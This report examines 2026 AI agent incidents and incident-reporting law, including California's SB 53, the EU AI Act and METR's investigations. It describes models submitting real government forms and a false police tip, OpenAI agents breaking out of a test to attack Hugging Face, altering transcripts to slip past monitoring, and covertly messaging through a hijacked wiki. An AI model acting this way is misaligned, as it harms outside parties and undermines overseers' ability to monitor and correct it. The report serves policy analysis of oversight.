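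Some of the cases look more like confusion than like a model pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. An unreleased model sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page.

Models also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. A department spokesman said all were incomplete and officials had not processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 were submitted in August 2025 and one in May 2026, but HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις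 για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. If the official's dates are right, Anthropic took about 13 months to discover the first 19. The department had received the forms but apparently did not know that an AI model had sent them.

On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and their spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

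Anthropic said the model seemed to have been producing example text rather than trying to deceive anyone, and that its instructions had not prohibited submitting forms. The company described the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, instead referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive. The police could read the false tip, but judging intention depends on the model's instructions and transcript, which Anthropic holds.

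### What outsiders could check

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can look for signs that the model should have known it was online. Another research group could show the same results to a different model and see whether it also recognises them as real. The group would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the replays, and its weights to repeat the tests of its internal activity. Those tests weakly suggested that the model had doubts it did not write down.

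METR has better terms for its investigation of the four incidents than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, whereas METR's on-site visits to OpenAI totalled six days. The investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees. AISI has said it also intends to work with METR on a review of its own case.

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments of incidents without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

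Two METR reviews of Anthropic came out in the following weeks, but neither investigated the break-ins. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own report, and worked under older terms that let the company veto publication. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions, but they could not check the company's claims against the underlying records.

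In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. He defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

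## What AI incident laws require developers to report and preserve

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what METR could see. Governments have begun to take over some of these decisions by requiring developers to report certain failures, and the Hugging Face attack was an early test of those laws. California did not require a report. OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack, although lawyers could dispute whether it had to. Neither California nor the EU required anyone outside the company to investigate.

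California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report certain safety incidents to state authorities (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework setting out their safety standards. California's law has applied since January 2026 and covers OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law is the newest and also requires a yearly independent audit.

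### Why California did not require a report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

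1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

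A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits the description of a cyberattack without such oversight, but nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, or damage on anything like that scale, which rules out the first three kinds.

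Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

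The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception, and it covers only tests designed to elicit that deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. If OpenAI's agents also deceived the company to escape its monitoring, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The outside investigators found that agents had altered some transcripts, though OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its monitors use. Both reports came out 16 days after the hearing. Even with these reports, someone would have to decide whether the changes were "deceptive techniques", whether they were aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and whether they demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would decide first, using transcripts it holds.

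The clause on loss of control raises a similar problem because SB 53 doesn't define the term. Suppose one of Anthropic's three break-ins had shut down a hospital's computers and injured a patient. Under its July explanation, Anthropic could have argued that it had set up the test badly but had not lost control of the model. Its September finding of misalignment would have made that argument much harder to defend. Whether Anthropic had to report the incident could therefore have depended on its own view of the cause, weeks before it ran the experiments that changed that view.

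SB 53 requires little detail in an incident report. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Only large developers can face a civil penalty for not reporting. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

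The law's limits partly result from a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators then narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

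Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that by asking for disclosure rather than imposing technical rules, the state leaves room for experiment and can base its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a reasonable case for light technical rules. But the state can only respond to demonstrated risks it hears about, and the Hugging Face attack demonstrated one without triggering a report.

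Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the Act requires a yearly review of only three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review covers which companies the law regulates but not what counts as an incident.

### Why OpenAI told the European Commission

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out the details. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity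 breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It has 60 days after that to submit a final report with a root-cause analysis.

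OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 19 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 24 July. It went public on 21 July. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials told Reuters OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. OpenAI therefore met the deadline if a briefing counts as a report. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests at least some of this contact was informal.

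Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, so OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report it. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The model behind about 95% of the agents was an unreleased prototype. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before they release a model.

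His argument is weaker for the other 5% of agents. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards switched off, and OpenAI was already selling that model. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, and it commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". That wording supports a duty to report at least Sol's part in the attack. However, a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models the Act leaves out.

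In a separate incident with no obvious harm, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in spring 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report on the incident but would not say when it had arrived.

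OpenAI's classification of the wiki incident could affect its reporting deadline. Under the Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, but misalignment that does no measurable damage has no clear deadline. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose its classification because of the deadline, and it did file a report. But a company that sincerely believes its agents were misaligned rather than hostile could conclude that it has more time to report, or that it doesn't have to.

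The Commission has stronger powers to check reports than California does. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. The Next Web reports that the unit with these powers had 36 staff when it received them. The unit oversees every large developer that sells in Europe.

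### The judgement that comes before the report

In the earlier drug example, the manufacturer had to report the woman's liver failure after her husband phoned, without deciding whether its drug was to blame. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to judge whether a loss of control caused an injury, or whether a model's behaviour was deceptive, before it knows whether it has anything to report. The Code sets a lower bar, requiring a company to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. This resembles the exception in US drug law for studies after approval.

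If a company reports only the events it believes its model caused, the regulator can't check the events it ruled out. Suppose a developer sees 100 serious events in a year, and misalignment contributed to 50 of them. If the law requires a report only when the developer concludes that its model was misaligned, and it concludes this for 30 of the 50, the regulator receives 30 reports. It can't find the other 20 cases because they are among the 70 events the developer didn't report. Under a rule like the main one for drugs, the regulator would receive all 100 reports and could reassess the cause of each event.

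Copying the drug rule would still be difficult. Drug companies use a drug's label to help separate urgent reports from routine ones. AI models have no exact equivalent, although SB 53 requires developers to publish each model's intended uses and restrictions. Volume is another problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised actions. If one in 10,000 contained something reportable, that search would have produced about 48,100 reports.

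A law could limit the number of reports by requiring them only for particular acts, such as an agent entering an outsider's computer without permission. The developer can usually tell from logs whether that happened, and would not have to decide whether the agent was misaligned, confused or badly instructed before reporting it. The laws now in force compare with the US drug rule as follows.

| | US drug rule | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
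|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an urgent report | Serious event that the label does not cover | Death or injury from loss of control or a breach of the weights; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer | Serious harm, cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Causal judgement before reporting | None, except for events in studies after approval | Yes | Reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm |
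| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report |
| Public data | Individual reports, without names | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Preservation of records | 10 years, including raw data | No rule for incident evidence | 5 years for information gathered under the reporting commitment |
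| Inspection | FDA can visit and copy records | None in the Act | AI Office can demand documents and request access to models |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The last row is the same for all three, but it matters less for drugs, because the FDA can check a manufacturer's analysis against the health records in Sentinel. An AI regulator usually has no such source, so it depends much more on what the developer has kept.

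### Evidence that developers need not keep

LaRoche's main criticism of the state laws is that they require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. SB 53, for example, has only one retention rule, which requires a developer that redacts part of a document it must publish, such as its safety framework, to keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require the developer to keep the transcripts, weights or network settings of a model that broke out of a test.

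The Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather on a serious incident for at least five years. This covers the material behind the company's own report, but it doesn't clearly cover transcripts nobody opened or the model itself. An outsider who wanted to reproduce the failure in 2028 might find a full written account but no model to run.

The root-cause analysis also does not have to go very deep. The Code calls for the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used" and any failure of safeguards. It does not mention training data or rewards. A developer could arguably satisfy this wording by explaining that someone had left a connection open, without examining why the model used it.

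EU law has a stronger rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical care or hiring. Under Article 73 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, if such a system causes a serious incident, its provider must not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives examples of such alterations, including replacing the components involved, overwriting datasets and changing log files. But the draft does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

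A strict ban on altering affected systems could conflict with the need to stop an attack. When OpenAI found its software store compromised on 5 July, such a ban could have left a dangerous flaw open while staff waited to reach a regulator. A sensible rule would let engineers fix the flaw immediately, provided they first copied the affected machines wherever this was safe.

Storing the evidence from one incident is cheap. If each of the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained 2 million tokens, at about four characters per token, they would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The weights take up far more space, but a company that can afford to train such a model can afford to store a copy. The bigger problem is the security risk of keeping a dangerous model. A developer could reduce it by encrypting the weights and letting investigators run the model only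 on isolated machines. OpenAI encrypted its prototype but did not offer to let the investigators rerun it this way.

Keeping everything in case it later matters is much harder to justify, because most transcripts are customers' private conversations. But if developers wait for a confirmed incident, the records may already be deleted. Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the model sent it. Had this happened in a customer's conversation under Anthropic's standard 30-day limit, the transcript would have been deleted six weeks before the discovery. As a compromise, developers could keep detailed records of tests and internal use, where privacy matters less, and preserve customers' records as soon as staff suspect a serious incident.

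*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify what developers must preserve. It also calls for "more reliable agent attribution", which here means tracing an agent to the company running it. If OpenAI's agents had carried a verifiable identifier, Hugging Face might have known to contact OpenAI days before OpenAI made the connection itself. An identifier would be less useful against agents that hide their origin, as one did in AISI's tests.

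### Reporting failures that did no harm

Most of the events OpenAI missed before July were near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. The Code also defines near misses, but it calls for data on them only in a report on a serious incident to which they seem connected. Under that rule, the AI Office would have learned of the message boards and attempted break-ins in May only after a later attack had done serious damage.

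GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. In OpenAI's case, a regulator could have learned about the message boards weeks before the attack under such a rule. The regulator might still not have acted, because OpenAI's own staff had the same facts and restarted the tests.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes that developers monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Because the proposal covers what a model does, regardless of why, no one would first have to decide whether the model was misaligned.

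The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack and at least the Anthropic break-ins in which a model took data. It probably would not have covered the German wiki, where no confidential information is known to have been at risk, or the early message boards inside OpenAI's systems. In Engadget's quotation, the company also asks for a duty to monitor but does not say what a developer would then have to report or to whom. In September OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework, and The Next Web asks whether the framework will set a threshold for misalignment that does no damage.

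Near misses are difficult to define because agents constantly try things that don't work. If every failed attempt to open a forbidden file were reportable, staff would spend their time filling in forms and regulators would struggle to find the cases that matter. One workable rule would require developers to report any agent that leaves its test environment, gains administrator access it was not given, or contacts outsiders without permission. That rule would have required OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access its staff noticed in late May.

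SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a developer that never searches its logs. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to check police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents. These sources can reveal a hijacked website but are unlikely to reveal a failure inside a private test.

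### Who would investigate

Several people in California's legislature doubt that reporting works even as intended. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the Act gives it no power to enter a company or question its staff. State Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success, according to Mission Local.

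GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In 2024, before the 2026 attacks, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, along with mandatory reporting by companies and a simple way for the public to report. Küsters takes aviation as his model because its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. An agency limited to released products would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

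An investigation agency would need the right to collect evidence without an invitation and the freedom to choose its own questions, both of which METR lacked at OpenAI. It would also need people who can read millions of words of transcripts, and many people with that skill work for AI companies or may want to. The Code defines an "independent external" party as one that does not depend on the company financially or operationally and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. It does not require signatories to bring in such a party after an incident.

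Audits are a partial substitute. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will visit once a year whether or not anything has gone wrong. But checking whether a company follows its safety procedures is different from finding out why a model broke into a server. If the auditor arrives ten months after a break-in, the relevant records may also be gone, unless the company was required to preserve them.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can examine the evidence before an incident becomes public. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Anthropic let in its first six, from METR, the following month. An evaluator with similar access at OpenAI in May might have recognised the message boards as a warning. Embedded evaluators have a role similar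 to that of the statistician who passed safety data to the outside board in Merck's APPROVe trial. But that board served a single trial with a fixed purpose, while the evaluators have to decide what to look at across a whole company. The pledges are also voluntary, and evaluators may find it harder to criticise people they work beside.

Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for critical-safety risks who report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules could help if a company hid a reportable incident. They would have less clearly covered someone who noticed the message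 boards in May, because an odd way for agents to pass messages did not yet look like a catastrophic danger.

### Reasons for keeping reports private

Developers and lawmakers have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed incident report can describe a flaw that others could exploit, contain customers' data, or show competitors how a model was trained. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues for getting timely, usable information to "the right sets of actors", which need not include the public.

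Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, but the institute found the details of how companies use it unclear. Under such an agreement, a developer can warn a competitor about a weakness without telling the people who were harmed or giving outsiders a way to check its explanation.

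Security is a strong reason to delay publishing an attack method, but once the flaw is fixed, it is a much weaker reason to withhold the date, the model, the type of harm and the suspected cause. Trade secrets can justify withholding training details from competitors, but not from an investigator bound by confidentiality.

California will publish much less than the FDA does. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised, aggregated report on critical safety incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the report may contain very little detail about any of them. If none qualify, readers will not be able to tell whether the models were safe or the threshold was too high.

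The most difficult objection to answer is that these laws may discourage candour. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less down, and a company that fears punishment may avoid looking for failures. The Commission tries to address this by stating on its reporting form that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. GovAI suggests trials of "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies that report early and openly.

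Protection from fines would offer little in California, where the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, but it would be worth more in the EU. In both places, companies probably worry more about their reputation and lawsuits from victims, and protection from fines would remove neither concern. A broad safe harbour would also excuse companies that had ignored earlier warnings. Limiting the protection to prompt reports, and withdrawing it from companies that destroy evidence or fail to fix known flaws, would reduce that risk. GovAI also recommends that developers submit plans to fix failures, that regulators check whether developers carry out those plans, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

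### What federal action could change

Mission Local reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026. The October guidance on "control incidents" from three federal agencies is voluntary.

SB 53 could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose to follow it. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the designated standards instead of the state's, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. Congress could also remove the state's rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

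Until then, much depends on how the states apply their own laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while governments check their claims, and says California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The field is small and has conflicts of interest, including in this study. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.
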